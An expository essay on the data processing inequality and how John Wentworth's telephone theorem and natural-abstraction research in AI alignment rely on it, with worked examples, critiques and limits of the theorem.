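# The data processing inequality in alignment arguments about abstraction and oversight

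## What does the data processing inequality say, and what does it leave out?

The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory. If a receiver learns about a source only through an intermediary, processing the intermediary's output cannot increase the amount of information it carries about the source.

Engineers use the theorem to set limits on communication systems, and statisticians use it to decide when a summary of the data is good enough. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, two lines of argument rest on it. John Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* starts from it to work out which facts about a system still matter far away, and papers from 2025 and 2026 use it to bound what human feedback and monitoring can convey. Both arguments are limited by what the theorem covers, which is less than the usual slogan, "post-processing cannot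 increase information", suggests.

### Mutual information and Markov chains

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X:

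I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric and nonnegative, and it equals zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

Mutual information is an average, so a single message can leave its reader worse informed than the average implies. For example, suppose a boiler is faulty one day in eight, and a warning light shows green on three days out of four and amber on the rest. Green always means no fault, while amber means a fault is as likely as not. The owner starts with 0.544 bits of uncertainty about the boiler. Green reduces this to zero, but amber raises it to one bit, leaving the owner less sure than before. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.25 bits, so the light carries 0.294 bits of information about the boiler. (The figures, but not the boiler scenario, come from an example in Cover and Thomas's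 1991 textbook, *Elements of Information Theory*.)

A night guard who sees only the light writes a line in a logbook, which the owner reads in the morning. The boiler, the light and the logbook form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. To anyone who knows the light's colour, the logbook gives no further information about the boiler. In symbols, p(x,y,z) = p(x) p(y|x) p(z|y). If the guard can also hear the boiler banging, the logbook depends on the boiler by a second route, and the three variables no longer form this Markov chain.

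### The inequality and its proof

Under the data processing inequality (Cover and Thomas, Theorem 2.8.1), if X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, then I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z). Whether the guard copies the colour, summarises a week of colours or runs them through a computer, the logbook carries at most 0.294 bits per day about the boiler.

The proof takes three lines. It uses the chain rule, which splits what two variables jointly reveal about X into what one reveals and what the other then adds. Applied to Y and Z in both orders, the rule gives

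I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Z|Y) is the information that Z adds about X for someone who already has Y. In a Markov chain it is zero by definition, so setting the two right-hand sides equal gives I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, because no mutual information can be, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

That last equation is more useful than the inequality because it gives the size of the loss, I(X;Y|Z), which is the information about X that the original message Y would add for someone who has only the processed message Z. A Markov chain is still a Markov chain when reversed, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(Y;Z) either. Each link therefore limits how much information the whole chain can carry. For example, a logbook with room only for a tick or a cross carries at most one bit per entry, even if the earlier links carry more.

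An exercise in Cover and Thomas describes a "helpful statistician" who processes the output of a communication channel and claims that this will increase the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry per use. The student has to show that the statistician is wrong and find when the processing does not reduce the capacity.

Processing Y into Z loses no information about X when I(X;Y|Z) = 0, and the inequality then holds with equality. Someone who sees only Z arrives at the same posterior, meaning the same probabilities over the possible values of X, as someone who sees Y. Statisticians call such a Z a sufficient statistic. For example, the number of heads in a hundred tosses of a coin is a sufficient statistic for the coin's unknown bias. All sequences with, say, 63 heads are equally likely whatever the bias, so the order of the tosses gives no further information about it.

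Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the question. The count of heads is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias but almost useless for learning whether the third toss came up heads. Some sufficient statistics are also more compressed than others. For draws from a bell curve with unknown mean, the averages of the odd-numbered and even-numbered draws are together sufficient, but the overall average is also sufficient and is only one number. Cover and Thomas call a sufficient statistic minimal when it is a function of every other sufficient statistic, which makes it the most compressed summary that loses nothing relevant.

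The inequality limits only information about X. A noisy intermediary can produce output with more entropy than its input, and in that sense it creates information. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes this new information as irrelevant to anything earlier in the chain. For example, a guard who adds a random number to each logbook entry makes the logbook harder to predict but no more informative about the boiler.

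### A bit passed down a line

How quickly information drains away depends on the links. Take a fair bit, 0 or 1, and pass it along a line of people who each flip it with probability 0.1, independently of one another. After two people the bit is wrong if exactly one of them flipped it, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. In general, as another exercise in Cover and Thomas has it, n such links behave like a single link with error probability

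q = ½(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)

and the surviving information is one bit minus the entropy of a coin with bias q.

| People in the line | Chance that the final bit is wrong | Bits that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 |

After the first few people, each further person cuts the remaining information by a little over a third. As the line grows, the information approaches zero for every flip probability except 0 and 1. If everyone always flips the bit, a listener who knows how many people stood in the line can recover the original bit, so no information is lost. The line loses information when a 0 and a 1 can come out the same, whether by chance or by a fixed rule such as always passing on a 0.

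The theorem also does not require this decay. The exercise forbids any encoding or decoding. If each person instead sends three copies of the bit, each exposed to its own 10% risk, and the next person takes a majority vote before passing it on, the error per link drops to 2.8%. About 0.24 bits then survive ten links, some thirty times as much as before. The inequality guarantees that information about the source never rises along the line, but it does not determine how fast that information falls, or whether it falls at all.

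### What the receiver already knows

The inequality limits only the information about the source that reaches the receiver through the chain. If the receiver also has information about the source from elsewhere, called side information, its total information about the source can exceed that limit.

The clearest example is the one-time key. A one-bit message M is encrypted with a secret key K, chosen by a fair coin toss. The ciphertext C equals M if K is 0 and the opposite of M if K is 1. An eavesdropper who sees C = 1 knows that either M = 1 and K = 0, or M = 0 and K = 1, but has no reason to change their earlier beliefs about M. So I(M;C) = 0, and no amount of computing on C will help them learn M. *Information Theory* defines this as perfect secrecy, meaning that the entropy of the message is the same before and after seeing the ciphertext. The key alone also gives no information about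 M, because the coin toss was independent of the message, but someone who has both C and K can work out M immediately.

On a careless reading this refutes the theorem, since a signal with zero bits about the message goes in and the whole message comes out. But M → C → Z is not a Markov chain when the reader who produces Z also holds the key. The correct chain is M → (C, K) → Z, and its ceiling is I(M;C,K), which is the full bit. With side information S in general, the quantity that limits the receiver is

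I(X;Y,S) = I(X;S) + I(X;Y|S)

and the second term can be larger than I(X;Y). Cover and Thomas give a small instance of the same effect: two independent fair bits share no information, yet they share half a bit for someone who knows their sum.

*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), which treats a counterpart of the theorem for individual strings of data, compares processing an uninformative signal to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime. The comparison holds as long as the interrogator knows nothing either. A detective who has a coat from the scene may learn a great deal from a witness who knows whose coat it is but nothing about the crime. Anyone who applies the inequality to a real receiver therefore has to ask first what the receiver already knows, including knowledge that is useless by itself.

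### What the receiver can compute

Mutual information does not measure the effort needed to extract information. Shannon (1945) asked whether a reader with unlimited time could solve a cipher, a problem he called "theoretical secrecy". Such a reader could solve most ciphers in daily use, but these ciphers are still safe because solving them would take too long.

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue from the example of RSA, a cipher with a public encryption key and a private decryption key. The ciphertext determines the plaintext, and a reader with infinite computing power could recover it. In Shannon's sense, then, the ciphertext has as much information about any subject as the plaintext does, even though it looks like noise to a reader who cannot break the code.

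Their remedy is to measure information relative to a reader. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to use, each of which takes a signal y and returns probabilities for the source. (The set must allow the reader to ignore the signal.) Define H_V(X|Y) as the lowest average surprise, −log₂ of the probability given to the true answer, that any rule in V achieves with the signal, and H_V(X) as the lowest achievable without it. The usable information is the difference:

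I_V(Y→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y)

If V contains every possible rule, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing can increase the usable information. Suppose the signal is a pair of fair bits, the question is whether they differ, and the reader can look at only one of them. The usable information is zero. If a helper compares the two bits and writes down the answer, the usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit. Decrypting an RSA message also increases the usable information without increasing the mutual information.

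Xu and colleagues describe this as invalidating the data processing inequality, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also writes that decryption "violates" it. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same mathematics in the opposite way, saying that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. This wording is better because the theorem is about I and holds with equality in the RSA case, where only the parallel statement about I_V fails.

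The gap between the two quantities is large in machine learning. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) list "information cannot be increased by deterministic transformations" as the first of three seeming paradoxes. The game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from simple rules and computation, without any human games, so it would be odd to say that it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues, too, resolve the paradox by limiting the observer's computing power, and they measure the structure that such an observer can extract from data.

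### Where does the processing function come from?

Lydia Nottingham defends the inequality against these examples in a blog post. Nottingham accepts the facts but argues that the choice of processing function adds information that the examples don't count. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure information from the standpoint of an agent that does not know the true probabilities, and find that for such an agent "processing can help". As Nottingham reconstructs their counterexample, the function subtracts the true mean of the distribution from each data point. The agent does not know that mean, so whoever supplies the function also supplies the mean. Against the decryption example, Nottingham argues that a code-breaker needs outside knowledge of the method, and of the language in order to recognise plaintext. Similarly, the functions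 that turn raw text into useful features come from training on far more data than the equations include.

The objection works against the hidden-mean example, because the mean is side information, just as the one-time key is. It also applies to learned features, but it is weaker against RSA. A code-breaker with the public key can encrypt each guess and compare the result with the ciphertext without knowing the language, and the decryption method is a fixed public procedure that carries no information about the particular message. The code-breaker lacks only time. Nottingham, who professes high uncertainty and no training in the field, has identified the role of outside knowledge, which raises the limit on what a reader can learn, but the counterexamples do not separate it from computation, which brings a reader closer to that limit.

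*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* illustrates both. In it, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) ask why engineers clean up images before classifying them. They prove that no processing can reduce the error rate of an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities. They then consider a classifier that must estimate the centres of two overlapping clouds of points from N labelled examples of each. Using an approximation that is accurate in high dimensions, they show that for every finite N, a suitable reduction in the number of dimensions lowers this classifier's error. With 50 examples per class and each centre two standard deviations from the midpoint, their formula gives an error of about 14% in 1,000 dimensions and 4% after reduction to 100, against 2.3% for the ideal classifier. The reduction must preserve the direction that separates the clouds, and they show how to learn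 that direction from unlabelled data, which is outside information of the sort Nottingham has in mind.

### A ceiling and the distance below it

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach a similar position in a dispute about self-improving AI. They argue that a model trained only to reproduce its own output has no direction of improvement, but they avoid relying too heavily on the data processing inequality, which they call "a foundational starting point, not a method-selection theorem". Two methods can be subject to the same upper bound on information even if only one of them finds the answer.

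Their illustration is a row of n boxes, one of which holds a prize. The full row identifies the position completely. A searcher who can open only b boxes obtains

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

bits on average. For 1,024 boxes that comes to 2.8 bits after 256 openings, 5.5 after 512, and 10 for a searcher who can open them all. The row never changes and neither does the ceiling of 10 bits.

Zenil and colleagues generalise this to "accessible information", the most information that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract from fixed evidence. It grows with the budget but never exceeds the ceiling, because every term in it is an ordinary mutual information. They require the procedure's output to be a prediction, an explanation or a decision of the kind under study. Without this restriction the definition would be useless, because a procedure that merely copied a ciphertext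 would count as extracting all the information it contains.

Processing can make information easier to use without adding any. The inequality covers only the amount of information, not how easy it is to use or whether it helps anyone. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026), which applies the inequality to AI assistants, makes both points about its own bound. An assistant's action cannot reflect more about a user's true state than the assistant's records contain, but it can reflect that state perfectly and still not help the user. Because the inequality gives only an upper bound, it also cannot show that missing information is what limits a particular assistant. Showing that requires giving the same assistant more to observe and checking whether it does better.

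## How does the telephone theorem follow from it?

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line until it comes out garbled. Wentworth's 2021 post treats the physical world as a very long game of this kind. Its main result, the telephone theorem, says that along an infinite Markov chain of messages, the amount of information each message carries about the first converges to a limit, and so does the posterior a listener would form from it. The data processing inequality is enough to show that the amount of information converges, but showing that the posterior converges takes a further argument.

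### Markov blankets around a toaster

Applying the inequality to a physical system requires a Markov chain, which Wentworth gets from Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that carries all the dependence between its inside and its outside, so someone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the outside from the inside. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) gives the cell membrane as an intuitive example, since every interaction between the cell's interior and its surroundings goes through it.

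Wentworth's example is a toaster whose temperature someone tries to measure from the air some distance away. Call the state of the toaster M₀. A thin layer of air around it has the state M₁, a second layer around the first has the state M₂, and so on outwards. Physical influences pass from place to neighbouring place, so the toaster can affect the second layer only by way of the first. The nested layers therefore form a Markov chain, M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …

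This works only if each message includes everything that crosses its layer. A toaster glows, and much of that radiation passes through the air without warming it. If M₁ recorded only air temperature, the radiation could affect M₂ without being recorded in M₁, and the messages would no longer form a Markov chain. Each message is therefore the complete physical state of a layer. Blankets can also extend through time. For example, the contents of a closed box interact with the rest of the world only through the walls, or through the state of the box when someone closes or opens it.

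Some changes along the chain lose no information. The air gets cooler with distance from the toaster, but if the drop is predictable, an observer can correct for it. Small air currents do lose information, because nobody can predict which way they shift the reading.

### Why the losses shrink

The inequality applies to every link, so

I(M₀;M₁) ≥ I(M₀;M₂) ≥ I(M₀;M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

A sequence of numbers that never rises and never goes below zero must approach a limit. As long as the first term is finite, which Wentworth assumes, the losses along the whole chain add up to a finite total, so every step far enough along the chain loses almost nothing. For example, if the first layer of air carries five bits of information about the toaster, at most five later steps can lose at least one bit, and at most 500 can lose at least a hundredth of a bit.

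Late steps in a long chain destroy little information, whether the chain preserves a great deal or has almost nothing left to lose. In the line of people who each flip a bit with probability 0.1, the tenth person destroys less than 0.005 bits, but only because about 0.013 bits were left.

### When two messages carry the same information

Wentworth explains in an appendix to the post when a step loses no information. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, a short technical note, spells out the condition for variables with finitely many values.

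In the chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂, the joint probability can be written as

P(m₀,m₁,m₂) = P(m₀|m₁) P(m₁,m₂)

Suppose M₂ carries as much information about M₀ as M₁ does. By the equality condition of the data processing inequality, M₁ then adds nothing about M₀ for someone who has M₂. So M₀ → M₂ → M₁ is a Markov chain too, and

P(m₀,m₁,m₂) = P(m₀|m₂) P(m₁,m₂)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and cancelling P(m₁,m₂) gives P(m₀|m₁) = P(m₀|m₂) for every pair of messages that can occur together. In other words, no information disappears between two messages only if a listener would reach the same posterior from either. Write fₙ(Mₙ) for the posterior over M₀ given the nth message. The condition becomes

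fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint, meaning that a quantity computed from one message always equals a quantity computed from the next. The note also proves the converse, that a step loses no information if such a constraint carries all the information about M₀.

The posterior alone always carries that information. Several messages may lead to the same posterior p. A listener who learns only that the message was one of these should average their posteriors, which are all p, so the listener also arrives at p. The posterior is therefore a sufficient statistic, in the terms of the previous section.

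Suppose the players in the party game garble the words but never change how many there are. The number of words is then a deterministic constraint, and the last player can report it correctly however long the line is. A listener may have to compute a conserved quantity differently at each step, as in the line where everyone always flips the bit.

### The formal version

Many chains lose a little at every step for ever, so the exact result does not cover them. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme, give a version that does, which Chan proved. It holds for any Markov chain whose variables are either discrete or have a probability density. For every such chain there are functions f₁, f₂, … with two properties:

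- fₙ(Mₙ) is a sufficient statistic, so P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|fₙ(Mₙ)).
- fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to some random variable f∞. For any tolerance, however small, the chance that fₙ(Mₙ) is further than that from f∞ approaches zero.

The posterior is one choice of fₙ that has both. The proof starts from the size of the loss between two messages. Pick a small number ε and go far enough along the chain that the information is within ε of its limit. Then, for every later message Mₙ₊ₖ,

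I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊ₖ) = I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊ₖ) < ε

Someone who has the later message would therefore learn almost nothing more about M₀ from the earlier one, so the two posteriors over M₀ are nearly always close together. This holds for every k, not just for the next step, which matters because a quantity that moves by a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on may never settle, even though each move is smaller than the last.

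Probability theorists already had a stronger form of this convergence. Cohn's *On the Tail Events of a Markov Chain* derives it from a theorem of Joseph Doob that was in a textbook by 1963. For a chain with a countable set of states, the posterior over an early state converges with probability 1, and the argument does not use mutual information. The limit is the posterior given the "tail" of the chain, which is whatever a listener can work out about the chain no matter how late they start listening. Cohn also proves that if the chain has only s states, its tail can distinguish at most s outcomes. A line of people who pass on a single bit can therefore preserve the answer to at most one yes-or-no question forever.

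What the theorem does not provide is a distance at which the posterior is close to its limit. Nor does it bound the size of the summary fₙ(Mₙ), which could be as complicated as M₀ itself. (Wentworth and Lorell (2025) later built approximation error into a separate set of theorems, about when the hidden variables in one agent's model determine those in another's.)

### Copying a piece of string

Wentworth's string example shows how a chain can lose information at every step without losing all of it. In the simple case, someone cuts a piece of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts a third piece to match the second, and so on. Each cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with variance σ², so after n cuts the total error has variance nσ².

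Suppose the original length was itself normal, with variance 3σ². A noisy measurement of a normal quantity carries ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits about it, where S is the variance of the quantity and N the variance of the noise. The nth string therefore carries

½ log₂(1 + 3/n)

bits about the original length. That is one bit after the first cut and 0.02 bits after the hundredth, and it approaches zero.

In Wentworth's version, each string serves as the template for two new ones before it is thrown away. Layer n then has 2ⁿ strings. Each is as closely related to the original as any other, so their average length is a sufficient statistic for the original length. The errors in layer n partly cancel in the average and add only σ²/2ⁿ to its variance. The total is

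σ²(½ + ¼ + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ)

which never reaches σ².

| Rounds of copying | Noise variance, one string | Bits about the original | Noise variance, average of 2ⁿ strings | Bits about the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | 1.00 | 0.5σ² | 1.40 |
| 2 | 2σ² | 0.66 | 0.75σ² | 1.16 |
| 10 | 10σ² | 0.19 | 0.999σ² | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100σ² | 0.02 | just under σ² | 1.00 |

If σ is 1 cm, a person who has seen no string is uncertain about the original length by 1.73 cm (one standard deviation). Seeing the hundredth string in the single line reduces that to 1.71 cm. With doubling, seeing the average of the strings reduces it to 0.87 cm, where it stays.

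Wentworth introduces the theorem under the heading "Information Not Perfectly Conserved Is Completely Lost". The doubling strings contradict this heading if it is taken literally, because every round of copying loses some information but one bit always remains. The size of the loss at a given step also doesn't determine whether any information survives. The eleventh doubling loses about 0.0003 bits and the hundred-and-first cut in the single line loses about 0.0002, yet the doubling strings keep a whole bit and the single line ends up with none.

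The relationship is also "deterministic" only in the limit. The averages of layers 9 and 10 typically differ by σ/32, and those of layers 19 and 20 by σ/1,024. The gap shrinks, but because the errors are continuous, the chance that two successive averages are exactly equal is zero in every round. The equation fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) therefore never holds at any finite step. The slogan is wrong on this point but the theorem is not, and Wentworth's post acknowledges the issue as "the big loophole".

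Constraints can also become deterministic by failing less and less often. Suppose each person in a line passes on a bit more carefully than the last, so that the first flips it with probability 0.1, the second with 0.01, the third with 0.001, and so on. About 0.53 bits of information survive the first person, and about 0.50 survive however long the line gets. The probability that two successive bits are equal approaches 1. Wentworth suspects that constraints which hold only in the limit always come from averaging independent noise, as with the strings. As described, this line is a counterexample, since nobody in it averages anything. In a physical system, though, something has to make the errors shrink, and averaging is an obvious candidate.

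### How many copies are enough?

Doubling preserves information in the string whatever the value of σ, but it does not always preserve information about a bit. Probability theorists study this problem as "broadcasting on trees". *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (2020) considers a tree in which a fair bit starts at the root and each point passes noisy copies to d others. The problem is to determine whether an entire distant layer still contains any information about the root bit.

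Whether information about the original bit survives depends on the Kesten–Stigum threshold, the starting point of *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2018). If p is the probability of a flip and d is the number of copies each person passes on, information survives forever when (1 − 2p)² × d is greater than 1 and dies out when it is less. With two copies per person and a 10% chance of a flip, the product is 1.28, so some information survives. With a 20% chance it is 0.72, and even a listener who hears everyone in a distant layer learns almost nothing. The threshold for two copies is a flip probability of about 14.6%. Bits are harder to preserve than lengths because a bad cut adds an error to the length but leaves the original length in the sum, whereas each chance of a flip weakens the bit's correlation with the original.

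Copying on this scale also requires more than 10³⁰ strings after 100 doublings. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* shows that a tree has to grow exponentially with depth to preserve a bit, but that networks in which each point combines several incoming copies can preserve it with layers that grow only as the logarithm of the depth. Similarly, if people cut each new string to the average length of the previous layer, n² strings in layer n are enough to keep the total noise variance below 1.65σ², and about 0.75 bits survive. With only n strings in layer n, the noise grows without limit and the information is still gradually lost.

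### A box of gas

Wentworth's other physical example is a gas in a sealed, rigid, insulated box, followed through time. Let M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on be the exact states of all its molecules at successive moments. Each state depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, so the states form a Markov chain.

The molecules collide chaotically, so a tiny uncertainty about one of them soon becomes a large uncertainty about many. Quantum mechanics guarantees that there is always some uncertainty to amplify. After enough collisions, a snapshot gives no information about where a particular molecule started. But the energy of the gas, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are the same in every snapshot. These are deterministic constraints in the exact sense, and anyone with a late snapshot can read off their original values. If there are no others, the posterior over M₀ spreads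 evenly across all the microscopic states that share those three values. By the symmetry of mutual information, the three numbers are also all that an early snapshot can contribute to a prediction about the distant future, even though a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. (Wentworth gives temperature, density and pressure as an equivalent list, but those are the same for a small box as for a large one, so the volume has to be added.)

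Chaos alone would not produce this result. If the molecules followed Newton's laws exactly and each snapshot were perfectly precise, every snapshot would determine the one before it, and no information about M₀ would be lost. The telephone theorem would still hold, with the complete state of the gas as the conserved quantity. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for conserved quantities, but the physics of the system determines which ones exist. Momentum is not conserved, because the molecules exchange it with the walls. Energy is not conserved either if the walls leak heat, however slowly. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for hours, but in the infinite-time limit that the theorem describes, the coffee is at room temperature and the flask contains no information about how hot it was.

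## Does the telephone theorem explain which abstractions are natural?

Wentworth believes that most of the concepts people use summarize information that is relevant at a distance. If physics determines which information is relevant at a distance, then very different minds in the same world, including AI systems, should form similar concepts. The telephone theorem only partly supports this view. It gives reason to expect stable summaries far along a chain, but it doesn't limit their size, and its guarantee holds only as the chain's length goes to infinity. Wentworth has since moved to other definitions of a natural abstraction, which fix some of these problems and still use the data processing inequality.

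### Why different minds might share concepts

Jenner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse doesn't need to track how each hair on the cat moves, because noise soon swamps any effect the hairs have. The cat's position and direction do affect what happens next, and they would matter just as much to a robot in the mouse's place.

The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions can be described by a particular kind of mathematics, about information that a system conserves or stores many times over. The telephone theorem bears only on the redundant information hypothesis. Jenner and colleagues noted that nobody had proved that training or evolution leads a mind to any particular set of abstractions.

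The evidence for universality is mixed. People often learn a new concept from one or two examples, and researchers have found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. But different training runs of the language model BERT generalise differently, and networks with the same architecture and data can learn different representations. Even where AI systems agree with people, they may do so because they learned from photographs, text and code that people made.

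The answer matters a lot for alignment because people care about things like families and music, not arrangements of atoms, so anyone who wants an AI system to pursue human values has to find those concepts in the system or put them there. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) proposes learning enough about abstraction to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, choose a good target among them, and point the AI's planning at it. A commenter on the post doubts that this will work for concepts such as love and humour, which may depend on how human minds are built. If they do, the concepts that matter most for alignment could be among the least natural.

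*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) makes the broader objection that minds share concepts because they have similar senses, goals and limitations. It describes a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. A player who scores by blackening the top half and whitening the bottom half has a use for the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", but one who scores by making the rim white and the centre black needs different concepts.

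Wentworth replied that a failure to converge under different goals would count against the hypothesis, provided that the systems share an environment and their goals demand fairly general abilities. Very capable systems need not have similar senses. Humans cannot see radio waves or infrared, but came to use both concepts. The pixel game is a poor test because it demands very little ability and because its pixels start out random, which leaves no information at a distance to summarise. But it does show that a goal can produce a useful concept without help from the environment, and some human concepts may have arisen this way.

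### Small summaries, and how many of them

The theorem does not require the surviving summary to be small or easy to interpret, since it also holds for a chain that loses nothing. But Wentworth had written that it was "basically proven" that a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can represent the information relevant far away. Jenner and colleagues objected that the theorems do not address the number of dimensions. Wentworth agreed and said that intuitions from physics had made it seem that deterministic constraints more or less had to be low-dimensional, which is "arguably not true in general".

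Cohn's result implies that a narrow channel would keep the summary small, but the layers of air around a toaster get larger with distance, so the result doesn't explain why the toaster's summary would be small. If a single temperature is enough to describe the toaster from across the room, that is because of how heat behaves.

Lang also objects that the theorem is about what increasingly distant messages reveal about one fixed variable, M₀, whereas a good concept has to help with predictions about many distant things. Suppose an object has 1,000 independent bits of detail, and 1,000 perfect wires each carry one of them to a different town. A one-bit summary survives along each wire, as Wentworth would hope. But anyone predicting what happens in all the towns needs all 1,000 bits.

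### When a lost message comes back

One LessWrong reader liked the theorem but objected that many real processes, unlike the game of telephone, can recover information at a later layer after several layers have lost it. For example, you can ask someone to repeat what you missed, perhaps a month later, or a person can have an insight, lose it, regain it and put it in a book.

The inequality rules this out for a true Markov chain, so the layers in the example must be incomplete. When the listener asks again, the answer comes from the speaker's memory. A blanket drawn after the first attempt therefore has to include that memory as well as the sound in the air, and a blanket that includes both still contains the information. The lost insight is similar. If two people independently discover the same fact about nature, that fact connects their discoveries, and every layer in between has to include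 it.

This reply saves the theorem but makes it less useful as an account of concepts. A layer that includes everything anyone might later consult has to include memories, archives and much of the physical world. The surviving information then includes any detail that somebody wrote down, however trivial, as long as the record lasts. A theory of concepts needs a way to distinguish facts recoverable from one archive from facts evident almost everywhere, and the chain does not supply one.

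### Are infinite chains any guide to finite ones?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shares Wentworth's hope. He reasons that anyone without perfect knowledge of a gas, even a superintelligence, has to predict its distant future from quantities such as its energy, and that "tree" and "window" are perhaps messier concepts of the same kind. But he found the mathematics "oversold and underwhelming", mainly because it seemed to apply only to infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows.

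Of the several versions of the theorem Wentworth had offered, Soares concentrated on one about an infinite collection of variables in which no item may repeat, rather than the Markov chain version from the 2021 post. Soares found a case where the mutual information in the limit differs from the limit of the mutual informations in finite systems, so a large finite system need not resemble the infinite one. This is a serious flaw in a theory meant to describe finite objects such as windows. But Soares goes too far in extending the complaint to the telephone theorem in general, because the data processing inequality behind the Markov chain version applies at every finite step.

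Even so, Jenner and colleagues think that most interesting abstractions apply at finite distances. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases that information before it reaches another galaxy. Wentworth accepted the criticism from both sides and admitted underestimating how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations.

At finite distances, the inequality does limit the number of large losses, as in the toaster example. If M₁ carries B bits about M₀, fewer than B/ε later steps can lose more than ε bits each. With 10 bits at the start, fewer than 100 steps can lose more than 0.1 bits each.

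The weakness of this bound is that small losses can add up until no information is left. A chain that starts with 10 bits and loses 0.01 bits at each step never loses more than 0.1 bits in one step, so the information seems nearly conserved throughout, but after 1,000 steps it is all gone.

A long enough chain must at least contain a stretch that loses little information. If 10,000 steps are divided into 100 blocks of 100, the blocks together lose at most 10 bits, so at least one loses no more than 0.1 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the posteriors at the two ends of that block differ, on average, by at most 19 percentage points in the probability they give to any event. Lowering that bound to 2 points for a 100-step block takes a chain of about a million steps.

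These figures assume that B is small. If the first layer around some object carried 10²² bits about it, roughly one for each molecule in a litre of air, the chain could lose a billion bits at each of ten trillion steps without violating the bound. The flat stretch could also come at the end, when no information remains.

Lang and colleagues describe a similar argument, which Wentworth had told them about, that needs no Markov chain. Take n variables that together carry information about a target Y, and remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss cannot exceed the entropy of Y. If Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, at least one removal loses at most 0.01 bits. Removing any other single variable at that point would lose no more. They call such a point a "plateau", and the hypothesis is that interesting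 abstractions are found there. The arithmetic guarantees a plateau but not an interesting one, since it may again come after all the information is gone.

### The experimental record

Wentworth developed the theory to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, and announced the project in 2021. Two years later, Jenner and colleagues worried that no major test had appeared. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, but this "basically did not work". Wentworth had also computed "local" natural abstractions in a network that generates images, which went "quite well". Neither experiment had been written up, so others could not judge how well the second had worked.

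An older simulation in the same programme, which is open to inspection, linked 1,000 normally distributed variables at random and measured the correlations among 100 of them. A single shared component accounted for about 98.9% of the correlation (measured by the size of the correlation matrix). When the links were weak, the variables were almost independent, and as the links got stronger, the system jumped to near-perfect correlation. This result fits the idea that what spreads through a noisy system is simple. But each variable was a single number, so there was little room for anything complicated to spread.

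Wentworth defended the thin record by saying that the experiments were meant to find the right answers quickly, not to produce a defensible case. This is reasonable for early research, but it gives outsiders little reason to change their minds.

### From distance to redundancy

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth replaces the single chain with redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. For example, any small patch of a gear is enough to work out how fast the whole gear is turning, but the velocity of one atom doesn't help predict the velocity of an atom on the far side.

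The formal definition uses resampling. Each step discards one variable's value and draws a new one from its distribution given all the other variables. The process then repeats with other variables. The successive states form a Markov chain, so by the data processing inequality, information about the original state never increases from one step to the next. The information that remains in the limit is redundant, meaning it must have been stored in more than one place.

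This answers Lang, because the same redundant information is meant to cover every pair of distant parts. Wentworth also argues that it includes whatever information survives along any chain of blankets in the system, although Jenner and colleagues found only a sketch of a proof.

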